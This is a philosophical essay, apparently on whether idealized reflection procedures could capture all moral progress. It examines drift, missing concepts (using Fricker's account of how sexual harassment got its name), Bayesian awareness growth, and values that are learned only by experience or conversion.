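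But a regime could keep getting better at learning about everything except whether its victims matter. To call that a blockage, Jaeggi has to think that a society ought to learn from the victims' experience, which is already a moral judgment. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, similarly argues that her account can't deliver substantive verdicts about progress unless it favours liberal values over the alternatives. Sauer points out that Jaeggi's discussion of women's emancipation relies on the idea that women became freer and more equal. He doesn't think she should be embarrassed about this. Ranking one society above another doesn't justify invading it, and a procedural standard ranks societies anyway, since some will have learned less than others.

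The example of coercion is harder to answer. Suppose a fever changes the planter's temperament, and he now finds the thought of owning people unbearable. Most people would say that his values have improved, although he deserves little credit for it. Buchanan and Powell could even count the change as moral progress in their robust sense, if the fever improved his moral capacities. Jaeggi's account has trouble with the case. Kitcher's does better, because an ideal conversation would presumably keep the change however it began. So if reflection makes changes progressive, it more plausibly does so through the verdict it would give than by causing them. That leaves open whether abolition is better because the conversation would endorse it, or is better anyway and would be endorsed for that reason.

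### How an improvement begins and how people recognise it

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about metaethics, has defended a narrower view than either Kitcher or Jaeggi. He holds that the only true form of moral progress is using careful philosophical reasoning to work out what people's values should be. He asks how anyone can know that a moral change was for the better if it didn't come from such reasoning. He suspects that most other moral change comes from status games, in which people compete for others' approval and end up amplifying more or less random parts of human motivation.

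The argument is about how people know that a change is an improvement, and it supports a weaker claim than Dai's conclusion. Suppose the planter frees his workers as part of a status game, because a duke he admires has freed his own. His granddaughter later goes through every argument she can find about slavery and concludes that he did the right thing. She now has good grounds for calling the change an improvement, and his motive doesn't weaken them. So Dai's question supports the claim that people need careful reasoning to *recognise* an improvement. It doesn't show that the improvement has to begin with such reasoning, still less that the reasoning makes it an improvement.

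Even the weaker claim is open to dispute. Sauer borrows a test from John Stuart Mill, which is to ask people who have lived under both arrangements which they prefer. Someone who has been enslaved and then freed can answer that without any philosophy. Sauer adds that he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. At least one case complicates this. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. The freed people hadn't asked for this, but some planters had also lived under both arrangements and preferred slavery. Anyone using the test has to explain why the planters' preference counts for less, and Dai could fairly say that explaining this well requires philosophical reasoning.

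If careful reasoning could recognise every moral improvement, a procedure of reflection could in principle discover them all too, which would support the claim that reflection can capture all moral progress. Given unlimited time, the procedure could describe one set of values after another, test each, and return the ones that passed, without needing a flash of insight. But this depends on two substantial conditions. The procedure must be able to describe every candidate beforehand, and it must be able to appreciate each one without having already lived by it.

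Dai's suspicion also applies to reasoning itself. Philosophers have reputations to protect, and if status games can change a whole society's values, they can probably influence philosophers' conclusions too. Dai thinks it is plausible that moral claims don't state facts at all, and that settling whether they do will also take careful philosophical reasoning.

### A random walk that looks like progress

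People feel surest about the changes that produced their own values. In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Yudkowsky has Subhan, a character in one of his dialogues, say that if people measure progress by how much a past society differed from their own, values that drift at random will also seem to have improved.

Suppose a value moves one step left or right along a line in each generation, depending on a coin toss. The average squared distance between its position today and its position *n* generations ago is *n*, so the typical distance is about √*n* steps. A society 100 generations back is typically about 10 steps away, one 25 generations back about 5, and one 4 generations back about 2. Someone alive today therefore sees the past getting steadily closer to what they consider the truth. If the coin tosses had gone differently, people would hold other values and see the same pattern.

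Yudkowsky first replies that people don't have to treat themselves as the moral high point. He can imagine descendants who are sure that chimpanzees are people and condemn his generation for how it treated them. But he admits that this doesn't prove there has been any progress. He wants evidence that moral change has a direction, and an explanation of how people who lacked a moral ideal came to have it. He also argues that defining progress as, say, people helping one another more doesn't supply the direction, because it always makes sense to ask whether more of that would be better. The computer scientist John McCarthy joked that if everyone lived for others all the time, life would be like ants following each other around in a circle.

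In the discussion below *Whither Moral Progress?*, one reader suggests counting how often moral judgments have flipped back, since a random walk should reverse more often than a process with a direction. This test is sensible only if the person counting picks the judgments before looking at how they turned out. Under the coin-toss model, about 8 values in 100 would go 100 generations without returning to where they started, so historians who look for norms that changed and stayed changed will find some whether or not there is any direction. Even if moral change does have a direction, it need not be progress. Another reader thinks that technology has pushed people's moral views in roughly one direction so far, and that future technology could push them the opposite way. For example, slavery might return if someone invented perfect mind control.

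Sauer has two answers to the general worry. First, the later view often grew out of the earlier one, under pressure from its internal contradictions and failed predictions, as evolutionary biology grew out of a theistic picture of nature. Two random positions on a line aren't related in that way. Second, he denies that past societies ever agreed with themselves. The claim that people in the American South thought slavery was fine leaves out the slaves and many others who wanted to abolish it. I think most readers would find the second answer better against the idea that moral views simply belong to their time, but it shows only that the right view was available to people then. Someone who already doubts that it is the right view will want a further reason.

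Kitcher's account is more vulnerable because he derives his ideal conversation from cases he selects from the standpoint of the present. If values had drifted differently, a philosopher could have studied different heroes and arrived at a different ideal conversation. Kitcher's definition does include the right sort of safeguard, since it counts a change as progress only if people would keep it indefinitely, and values that drift at random never settle. But nobody can observe whether a change lasts indefinitely, and a few generations of stability are weak evidence that it would do so under conditions no society has met.

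### Why insist on good conditions?

Enoch uses the example of a watch to raise a different difficulty. People charge a watch's battery so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Someone who thinks reflection makes values right can't give the same reason for insisting on good conditions, because on their view the right values do depend on reflection. Enoch says it would be ad hoc to justify the conditions by saying they give more plausible results. If a philosopher adds mutual sympathy to the conditions because slaveholders would otherwise keep their slaves, the philosopher already knows what the answer should be.

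Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, thinks Enoch has overlooked the obvious reason. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester has them clean their palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order. The tester doesn't need a view about which flavour the person should prefer. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each ice cream, and what a flavour tastes like is an ordinary fact. Full information does the same for larger choices. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression of it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it really is.

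This answer is good but limited. Sobel defends it only for well-being, though he thinks it also extends to reasons for action. It also justifies only one of Kitcher's conditions, because the ice-cream test doesn't require the taster to sympathise with anyone. An accurate impression of life as a field hand may horrify the planter, or he may understand it perfectly and not care. Sobel also reports that Enoch exempts theorists who openly propose a revised understanding of value and don't claim to describe what people already mean by it. Enoch has since answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

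Kitcher can also justify sympathy and equality by their usefulness, which doesn't require them to track any truth. If the function of ethics is to repair the failures of altruism that make life together so difficult, a conversation among sympathetic equals may be the best way to do that.

It is hard to say why the job matters. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* finds two answers in Kitcher's work. The first is that people want to avoid the unpleasantness of living with others who care too little about them. That explains why they would want the tool, but it makes morality a means to getting on with their own projects. The second is that caring more about others is good in itself. That sounds like morality, but the procedure then rests on a moral claim that it didn't produce. As a possible way out, the paper suggests that morality might be one of the shared projects that create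 facts, as people's joint participation creates money and marriage, but it leaves this as a hope. The comparison with money is also a little worrying, because a society can create the institution of slave ownership in the same way.

### A flawless process with a bad start

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), imagine someone who follows the method perfectly, but whose initial considered judgments include that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person might reach equilibrium and still hold an unreasonable view. If so, reaching equilibrium can't be what makes a view reasonable, and it is hard to see how it could make a change of view an improvement.

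Defenders of the method have replied by asking for more than agreement. Baumberger and Brun require that enough of the final commitments have some credibility apart from their fit with the rest. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the role of considered judgments. Either requirement might exclude the random killer. But Kelly and McGrath can accept this and ask where the independent credibility comes from. If some judgments are reasonable before the procedure begins, the procedure doesn't fully explain why its results are reasonable. This is a serious concession for a pure proceduralist, though not for someone who uses reflective equilibrium as a way of finding things out.

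Kitcher's conversation seems safer because it includes other people. Anyone who proposed random killing would need the possible victims to agree. But everyone in the conversation may start with the same mistake. Kitcher discusses what he calls *false consciousness*, in which a society tells some of its members that certain kinds of life are not for them, and they accept it. In an extreme case, no woman objects to the limits on women's lives, and sympathetic men who listen carefully hear no complaint, so nobody raises the subject.

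Full information would fix part of this problem by correcting women who accept the limits because they believe they lack the intelligence for education, or that no other arrangement is possible. Kitcher adds a rule that societies should review such limits from time to time even when nobody complains. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that a pure proceduralist can't justify this rule. The fact that the women acquired their beliefs in an unjust society isn't enough to support it, because they might have formed the same beliefs in a free one. Nor can the proceduralist say that an unjust upbringing leads people away from the moral truth, since on this view there is no moral truth apart from the procedure.

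The paper concludes that the pure proceduralist must either bring in an independent standard or accept that, without complaints, a society does nothing wrong by staying as it is. It argues that the second option is more reasonable than it sounds, because people almost always learn that something is morally wrong when somebody tells them. That is probably true of most people most of the time. But saving the capture claim this way has serious drawbacks. Animals and infants can't raise complaints, and oppression thorough enough to silence every complaint would leave a society with nothing to improve.

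### What the capture claim says on each view

For a moral realist, the capture claim is a prediction about where a process of human thought would lead, and it could be false even if everyone who reflected well came to agree. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* distinguishes whether people would converge from whether there is an independent moral truth. Realists and anti-realists alike can expect either convergence or permanent disagreement. It also raises the question of whether the arguments that would bring people together form a single process that someone could write down, or only a jumble of ideas. If they are a jumble, the capture claim may fail even if reflection leads everyone to the right moral views.

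For an idealizing subjectivist, an idealization defines a person's better values, so it can't miss any of them. But Railton's advisor, Yudkowsky's extrapolation and Gloor's mansion are different idealizations, and they might give the same planter different values. The subjectivist therefore has to justify the choice of one idealization as the standard of value, for a reason that doesn't depend on liking its results, and show that a procedure someone could actually specify matches it. Sobel's argument provides such a reason for requiring accurate information, but not for choosing how long the person reflects or in whose company.

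Pure proceduralism makes the capture claim true by definition only if it relies on a single procedure fixed in advance, and neither Kitcher nor Jaeggi offers one. Kitcher expects people's conception of the ideal conversation to keep developing, with no final version. Jaeggi says that learning is not like steadily filling a glass, because the glass itself changes. On their accounts, people who reflect in a later and better way could endorse changes that today's best procedure would lead them to reject. To defend the capture claim, a proceduralist has to show that some procedure people could write down now would also lead them to those later ways of reflecting.

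## Can deliberators reach a moral idea for which they have no concept?

Deliberators with unlimited time could test every set of values they can describe, but they may be unable to describe some sets. Someone without the concept of a natural right can't test the claim that everyone has natural rights. If some moral improvements depend on concepts that nobody has yet, people could reason perfectly with the concepts they have and still miss those improvements.

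### Rorty's logical space

In *Feminism and Pragmatism* (1990), the pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty argues that moral progress often works this way. He thinks some moral progress depends on enlarging "logical space", the range of things people can state and make plausible in the language they have. Many moral philosophers assume instead that this space is already large enough for any rational person in any period to have considered every difference that matters morally.

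Rorty takes an example from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. An American court allowed women to be kept out of jobs as prison guards because they were so likely to be raped. MacKinnon complained that the judges didn't see the conditions that put women at risk as something that could change. Rorty concludes that people notice an assumption only once somebody can make its denial sound plausible. Until then, a woman who rejects it sounds crazy, perhaps even to herself, because she learned to describe her life in the language of people who benefit from the assumption. When Olympe de Gouges claimed for women the rights that the French revolutionaries had declared for men, even the most radical men of her time thought she was mad.

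Rorty applies this to reflective equilibrium, where people's reactions to particular cases serve as the data. On his reading, MacKinnon thinks that principles of equal rights can't do much to change those reactions, so feminists have to change the data by getting people to feel rage where they used to feel indifference, and indifference where they used to recoil. New language can do this, including old words used in ways that sound absurd at first.

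The wide version of the method lets people give up their starting judgments, but only for a reason, such as a conflict with something they believe more firmly. Rorty thinks a new way of talking can cause people to change a belief without giving them a reason to, and that most moral and intellectual progress comes from changes that aren't logical inferences. He concludes that there is "no method or procedure to be followed except courageous and imaginative experimentation".

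Rorty's discussion of the poet Adrienne Rich strengthens the point. As a young woman, Rich felt split between the girl who wrote poems and the girl who was supposed to define herself by her relationships with men. Rorty says that she could have given a true answer to any intelligible question about herself. But she lacked a way to fit the true descriptions together, while young men had been able to take one from Byron and Goethe for more than a century. This is a problem for Firth's ideal observer and Railton's informed advisor, whose main advantage over ordinary people is knowing more facts. Someone could know every truth about Rich that the old vocabulary could express and still not think of a new way for a woman to be a poet.

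However, Rorty himself says that enlarging logical space isn't always progress. His example is that describing the destruction of a helpless minority as a purification of Europe's moral life sounds crazy at most times, but didn't under the Inquisition and the Nazis. He also denies that anything beyond a group's own point of view makes the feminist description the better one. In the lecture he criticises the philosopher Sabina Lovibond, who had held that feminism is committed to getting rid of self-interested distortions in how people think. In her reply, *Feminism and pragmatism*, she disputes his claim that pragmatism suits feminism.

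This matters for anyone who wants to use Rorty's argument against the capture claim, because they need to say that reflection would have missed an *improvement*, and he offers only a change that later people are glad of. But the argument about language doesn't depend on his view of truth. A moral realist can also hold that a wrong existed all along and that people had no words for it.

### Old concepts, better understood

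In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) argues against new moral concepts on the grounds that if a reformer relied on a totally new one, other people would have nothing to connect it to, so they couldn't take it in and it couldn't change their society. She infers that past societies went wrong because they refused to examine what they were doing, not because they were ignorant of moral ideas that came later.

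If she is right, the capture claim is much easier to defend. The planter of 1750 already has the concept of injustice and uses it freely when he talks about Englishmen, so a procedure that made him examine his estate honestly wouldn't have to give him a new concept. One of Rorty's own examples also fits her view, because the Canadian feminists in it won their case with a word everyone already knew. In the 1920s, they argued that the word "persons" in the law on who could become a senator included women. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed because nobody had ever read the word that way, but a higher court in London later overruled it.

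But Moody-Adams's argument only excludes concepts with no connection to the old ones, and few people claim that progress needs those. In chess, a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. Anyone who knows the rules can understand that definition, yet a beginner can play for months without thinking of forks, and plays differently once they have the concept. Many moral concepts could be like this. People can explain them in old words, although no single old word meant the same thing.

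Moody-Adams might reply that the beginner has only deepened their understanding of "attack". But the capture claim depends on whether deliberators could reach the idea by thinking, whatever they then call it.

Her historical claim matters more. It is plausible that slaveholders refused to look, since they had a great deal to lose by looking. Refusal is a much less natural explanation for people who lacked a concept for something being done to *them*.

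### How sexual harassment got its name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses a case like this in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood had worked for eight years in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University. An eminent professor kept brushing against her breasts, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs. She developed back and neck pain, asked for a transfer, and resigned after she didn't get one. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. Wood couldn't find a way to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal. The authorities turned down her claim.

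Wood, the professor and the official all lacked the concept of sexual harassment. Fricker points out that this gap harmed only Wood, and that it suited the professor quite well. Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice*. It happens when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience, or get others to make sense of it, because their group has had too little say in forming the concepts that a society shares. Fricker contrasts it with having a disease that medicine hasn't yet identified, which is just bad luck. Wood's difficulty was more than bad luck, because men held most of the positions in law, journalism, politics and universities that shape a society's vocabulary.

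Wood knew the professor's behaviour was making her ill, and she knew enough to avoid the lift. But she didn't know whether this happened to other women, and she had no description of it that an official would accept as a reason for leaving a job.

The concept came out of conversation. From 1969, groups in the American women's liberation movement had been holding consciousness-raising sessions, in which women compared their lives and often found that others shared the problems they had blamed on their own failings. Wood asked for help from Lin Farley, who was teaching a course at Cornell on women and work and had heard similar stories from her students. They decided to hold a public meeting in 1975, and eight women met in an office to decide what to put on the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job". None of these seemed right,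 because they wanted a term for a range of persistent behaviour, both blatant and subtle. Then somebody suggested "harassment", and they all agreed at once.

Now a woman in Wood's position could tell an official in two words why she had left. She could also see that she was right to be angry and had no reason to doubt herself. Researchers could ask people about harassment, and about 40% of women in surveys of US federal employees between 1980 and 1994 said they had experienced it. MacKinnon argued in a 1979 book that it was a form of sex discrimination. In 1986 the US Supreme Court agreed that it could be, even when the victim hadn't lost any pay.

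Moody-Adams's answer, that the idea of sexual harassment is a deeper grasp of an old concept rather than a new one, has some merit. "Harassment" was an old word, and the women already knew what coercion and unfairness were. But a person could understand unfairness very well and still know nothing about this pattern, such as how a man's control over a woman's job keeps her quiet. The narrower idea also seems to have come first, since people saw what was happening to women like Wood and then changed their view of what fairness at work requires.

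Her point about refusal explains more of what happened later. Once the term was in common use, many people knew what it meant and still didn't apply it to colleagues they admired. The concept was more than forty years old in 2017, when women began posting their experiences under the hashtag #MeToo.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation* asks whether the facts behind concepts such as "genocide" and "sexual harassment" were already there to be discovered. The question is awkward for Rorty, who thinks men's past oppression of women was wrong mostly because of what it stopped women from becoming, and less because it was unjust to the women they already were. That seems wrong in Wood's case. Most people would say that the professor wronged her in the lift, months before anyone had a word for what he did.

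### Reasoning over a fixed list of possibilities

Bayesian models of belief give this difficulty a precise form. A Bayesian reasoner has a set of propositions and assigns each a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that behaves like a probability. On learning that *A* is true, the reasoner changes their credence in any other proposition *B* to

*P*(*B* | *A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) / *P*(*A*).

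This only works if *A* and *B* are already in the set. A proposition that the reasoner can't represent has no probability, not even zero, and no amount of evidence about the other propositions will give it one.

Suppose a woman's colleague wonders why a supervisor treats her as he does. The colleague can think of two explanations: he is being friendly and she misreads him, or he is making clumsy advances that he believes are welcome. The colleague gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. If the colleague then notices her taking the stairs to avoid him, the probabilities might change to 0.3 and 0.7. But they will always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a third explanation, that he knows she hates how he treats her and carries on because she can't afford to lose her job.

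*Awareness growth* means coming to consider a possibility that one previously could not represent. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two simple kinds, using the example of someone guessing which foreign film the local cinema is showing. If this person has thought only of thrillers and comedies and then realises it could be a drama, the set of possibilities *expands*. If they realise that the film's French or German could be easy or difficult to follow, each old possibility splits in two, which is *refinement*.

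The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both kinds. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, keep the ratios between old probabilities the same when awareness grows. If *A* and *B* are old propositions that can't both be true, and *P*⁺ stands for the credences afterwards, then

*P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*).

Suppose the colleague now thinks of the third explanation and gives it 0.25. The other two have to share the remaining 0.75 in the same proportions as before.

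| Explanation of the supervisor's conduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He is being friendly, and she misreads him | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| He is making clumsy advances that he believes are welcome | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| He knows she hates it, and relies on her needing the job | Not considered | 0.25 |

The first explanation is still one and a half times as likely as the second. If the colleague later rules out the third, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original figures, since 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. The rule seems sensible here, because just thinking of another explanation is no obvious reason to change how the first two compare. But the rule doesn't provide the figure of 0.25 or a way to come up with the third explanation.

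### When the old odds should change

Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule under the assumptions its defenders make, but deny that rational people must always follow it. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives an example of how the rule fails. You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also assign 0.5 to the proposition that a tenant is singing. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

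If the old ratios stay the same, the landlord must be as likely as Bob and also as likely as "a tenant". So Bob and "a tenant" must be equally likely, and the other tenant, the possibility you have just thought of, gets a probability of zero. The natural response is instead to become more confident that the singer is a tenant rather than the landlord.

The same thing happens to the woman's colleague. At first, clumsy advances were the only sexual explanation on the list, so the colleague's credence in "his conduct is sexual" was also 0.4, against 0.6 for friendliness. Adding the third explanation raises this to 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, against 0.45 for friendliness. The colleague first thought the supervisor was probably just being friendly and now thinks he probably isn't, without having learned anything new about what he did. This change of mind looks reasonable. To keep the old odds on both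 "clumsy advances" and "sexual", the colleague would have to give the third explanation no credence.

Mahtani also discusses a more limited rule proposed by Steele and Stefánsson. Roughly, it preserves the ratio between two old propositions only when the new possibility doesn't favour one of them over the other. This gives a good result in the shower case, but Mahtani has a second example with the same structure. You give 0.5 each to heads and tails on a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Heads and lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the limited rule keeps them equally likely. Stonehenge must also get some credence, so heads falls below 0.5, which is absurd for a fair coin. This time tails should stay at 0.5 and only lion should become less likely.

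So two cases can be identical in the model and still call for different responses. Mahtani concludes that the right response depends on the attitudes people were disposed to have towards the possibility before they thought of it. Most people are disposed to treat the two sides of a coin as equally likely whatever is engraved on them, but they have no such disposition about landlords and tenants.

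Steele and Stefánsson think awareness growth replaces the old set of possibilities with an entirely new one, because it changes how a person understands the relations between propositions. Someone who has the concept of sexual harassment may stop treating "he is friendly" and "he is harassing her" as rival explanations, since a man can be friendly while he harasses someone. "He is friendly" then no longer rules out what it used to, and it isn't clear which old probability the person should preserve.

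The technical debate is still open. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to the counterexamples by splitting the change into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and only then extends their beliefs to it. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) replies to critics of his own version of the rule. Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that theorists of credence don't yet have a satisfactory account of such changes.

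de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism. Many people think it could handle awareness growth only with a catch-all proposition such as "something I haven't thought of", and that such propositions are defective. She argues that this objection fails, and that growing in awareness means becoming able to make finer distinctions. If the colleague had set aside 0.25 for "some other explanation" from the start, the concept of harassment would only pick out something within that portion. This may well solve the problem about probabilities. But leaving room for an unknown idea doesn't bring anyone closer to having it, and a colleague who gives 0.25 to "something else" still has no idea what to complain about.

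The reverse Bayesian model is also an odd fit for moral change. Karni and Vierø assume that how people rank gambles over outcomes doesn't depend on which acts they are considering. That is reasonable for someone choosing a film. When people acquire a new moral concept, though, they often re-rank things they already knew about. The colleague may have preferred a quiet department to a formal complaint, and may now prefer the complaint. (Whether richer formal models can represent this better is a separate question.)

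### Inventing concepts while deliberating

Defenders of reflection can reply that real deliberators aren't limited to a fixed list of propositions, because they can invent concepts as they go along. The women at Cornell did this when they tried out several descriptions of a set of cases and kept the one that fitted best. What they did is close to reflective equilibrium, even though it is one of the standard examples of progress through new concepts.

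A single person can sometimes develop the missing concept. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in a 1944 book, combining a Greek word for a people with a Latin ending for killing. In 1933 he had proposed making "barbarity" and "vandalism" international crimes, but those terms hadn't caught on.

The reply also answers the worry that a procedure "fixed in advance" must have a fixed vocabulary. The capture claim requires only that the rules be fixed beforehand. A parliament can keep the same rules of debate for a century while its members argue about things nobody could have described when the rules were adopted.

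With unlimited time, deliberators could work through every definition that can be stated in their present language, including "sexual advances that a person doesn't want, from someone with power over their job". In principle, then, they could reach any definable concept. But they would also come across a definition for every pointless category anyone could think up, so they would still have to notice which concepts matter. At Cornell, people noticed that this one mattered because some of them had experienced such advances.

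Procedures that rely on one person are therefore weaker than they seem. In HCH, the planter could ask a million copies of himself to propose new moral concepts, but if one copy proposed a good one, the others might well find it as uninteresting as he would. Rorty, following the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye, argues that even brave and imaginative people can't establish a new way of describing themselves on their own, because unless others use the words too, they can't tell whether they are making sense or raving.

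Kitcher's conversation is better because it includes everyone affected, but it begins when someone raises a complaint, and Wood could hardly put hers into words. Rorty sees separatist groups as part of the answer, because women can work out their own descriptions there before they have to defend them to men. A procedure could include a rule that lets any participants meet apart from the rest for as long as they like and bring back whatever terms they find useful. Someone could write that rule without having heard of sexual harassment, so it doesn't presuppose the concept the participants lack.

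A procedure of reflection can include lucky accidents, such as hitting on a new word, as long as people assess the results afterwards. Rorty could object that hitting on a word isn't reasoning, so any improvement that follows doesn't come from reflection, but the later assessment is part of the procedure too. It is needed because new language has also helped people to think of massacre as purification.

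A more serious version of his objection is about who assesses the new language. If the language changes people's reactions, those who judge it favourably are the ones it has already changed, and their earlier selves might have called it crazy. This doesn't seem much of a problem in Wood's case. The official who turned her down already understood fear, illness, lost wages and being touched against one's will. Someone could have used those ideas to explain to him why the new concept was worth having, and he could have judged the explanation by standards he already held.

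This creates a dilemma for critics of reflection. If people can explain a new concept in terms that others already understand, then deliberators could in principle have built and judged it themselves. If nobody can, critics have to answer Moody-Adams's question and explain how the concept ever spread. Their best remaining candidates are concepts that people grasp only by using them for a while or by living in a certain way, and those raise the issue of learning by experience.

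So the argument from missing concepts succeeds against models that fix the language in advance, such as a Bayesian reasoner with a closed set of propositions or an ideal advisor whose only advantage is knowing every fact that people can state today. It doesn't show that reflection fails when people can coin new terms and try them out on one another.

However, the capture claim requires the procedure to produce the improvement *reliably*, and people who are able to invent a concept may still be unlikely to do so. Men had been treating women at work as the professor treated Wood for a very long time before anyone named the behaviour in 1975. Defenders can fairly reply that most of those women had little time or safety to reflect and few people to reflect with, so the delay may show little about what would happen in good conditions. But defenders still need a positive reason to think that deliberators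 in good conditions would find the concepts they lack, when those deliberators may have no idea that anything is missing.

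## Can deliberation reach values that are learned only by experience or conversion?

Someone who has never suffered sexual harassment can still understand the concept if another person explains it. Some things people value seem harder to explain. A parent's love for a child or a convert's faith may make full sense only to people who already have it. If some moral improvements are like this, deliberators could have every concept they need and still never come to care about the right things.

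### Reasoning from the motives people already have

The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *Internal and external reasons* (1981) that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He understands both motives and deliberation broadly. Motives include desires, loyalties, long-term projects, emotional reactions and habits of judgement, and they needn't be selfish. Deliberation includes working out how to combine two aims, deciding which matters more when they conflict, and imagining an outcome in enough detail to start or stop wanting it.

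Williams tests the claim on Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen comes from a line of soldiers, and his family insist that he has a reason to join the army. He hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however much he thought about it. Moving speeches about honour might change his mind, but that wouldn't show that the family were right. They would have to claim that he would change his mind if he considered the matter properly. Williams takes this to mean deliberating rationally, which requires a motive to start from. If Owen had such a motive, he would have had a reason of the ordinary kind all along.

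On Williams's view, a planter whose motives offer no route to rejecting slavery has no reason to reject it. Others can sensibly call him cruel or selfish, but Williams would regard calling him irrational as bluff. Williams adds that people can seldom know that someone has no such route. The planter of 1750 probably has several, since he already condemns the same treatment of Englishmen.

On Williams's view, people have no reason to adopt a value that they couldn't reach by deliberating from their present motives. If he is right, it isn't clear that a reflection procedure misses anything when it fails to reach such a value. A critic of reflection still needs to identify a value that people have reason to adopt even though they couldn't reach it this way.

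### Conversion and attention

John McDowell tries to account for such values in *Might there be external reasons?*, a 1995 reply to Williams. He grants that Owen's family need Owen to consider the matter properly, but denies that this requires deliberation. A good upbringing lets people see the point of honesty or kindness, which nobody derives from what they wanted as infants. Someone whose upbringing failed to do this may have no motive from which an argument for kindness could start. McDowell suggests that something like a conversion could still lead them to see matters correctly, and that what they then see was a reason for them all along.

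Similarly, Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), treats conversion as a psychological mechanism separate from deliberation, and argues that the resulting beliefs about reasons can move people to act without help from another motive.

But converts can come to see matters wrongly. If Owen woke up one morning passionate about the regiment, his family would say that he had finally come to see matters correctly. McDowell, like any moral realist, can answer that only some converts see what is really there. But this doesn't help anyone write a procedure, because "convert people to the values that are really there" is another version of "return the best values". Sincere conversions can also be incomplete. John Newton, an English sailor in the slave trade, turned to Christianity during a storm in 1748. He went on to captain slave ships and published his attack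 on the trade forty years after the storm.

Williams says there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and he thinks a theory of practical reasoning should preserve that vagueness. Anyone who fixes a procedure in advance can't preserve it, because they have to decide which changes of mind count. If they allow only arguments, deliberators may miss what McDowell thinks a person can come to see through conversion. But if they allow every change of heart, even a sudden passion for army life counts as a result of reflection.

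Iris Murdoch's best-known example, from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), lies somewhere between argument and conversion. A woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but common, noisy and childish, though she is too polite to show it. To ensure that only the mother-in-law's view changes, Murdoch supposes that the young woman has moved abroad or died. The mother-in-law then admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and makes herself look again. Over time she comes to see the young woman as simple, cheerful and youthful, and to like her for it.

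The mother-in-law comes to see her daughter-in-law as cheerful rather than noisy without a new fact or an argument to change her mind, since the same laughter at dinner fits both descriptions equally well. But she wants to be fair and suspects her own jealousy, which gives her a motive to start from, so Williams could probably count what she does as deliberation. A good reflection procedure therefore has to allow for patient attention to particular people as well as for arguments. This is less help with the planter, because a procedure can give him years to think about a man who has cut his cane since boyhood, but it can't make him suspect himself.

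Murdoch concedes that some people would say the mother-in-law is deluding herself, but replies that she is picturing a case in which love or justice moves the woman. Murdoch can stipulate this motive because she invented the character, whereas deliberators would have to find out whether love or justice was moving them.

### Experiences that change people's values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes changes that attention alone may not bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* defines such an experience as one that teaches people what it is like, which they couldn't have learned without having it, and changes things such as their core preferences and life goals. Falling in love for the first time does both, while tasting durian, a pungent fruit, usually does only the first. According to the Open Encyclopedia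 of Cognitive Science's entry of the same name, becoming a parent is a standard example of an experience that changes who someone is, and they can't learn beforehand from other people's testimony what it will be like to be that person. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, connect transformative experiences with human vulnerability, dependence and affliction, and argue that many build up gradually.

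Learning what something is like poses little problem for the capture claim. If deliberators need to know how durian tastes, the procedure can let them taste it. A change in values is a harder problem, because the experience that informs people also changes the standard they use to judge what they learn. Paul imagines people who can choose to become vampires. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. Their enthusiasm is some evidence, but we would also expect it if becoming a vampire simply made people like being vampires.

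Making a choice can also lead someone to prefer the alternative. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who would prefer to be single if she married, and to be married if she stayed single. She could know this in advance and still have no stable preference to guide her choice.

### Can one mind compare very different lives?

David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that no mind may be able to fully understand every life a person could lead and judge them all from a single standpoint. An ideal advisor who could do this would seem to solve the problem of values learned only by experience. Sobel and Rosati were criticising theories of what is good for one person, but their arguments matter for morality too, because a moral verdict on slavery or factory farming depends partly on what it is like to be enslaved or factory farmed.

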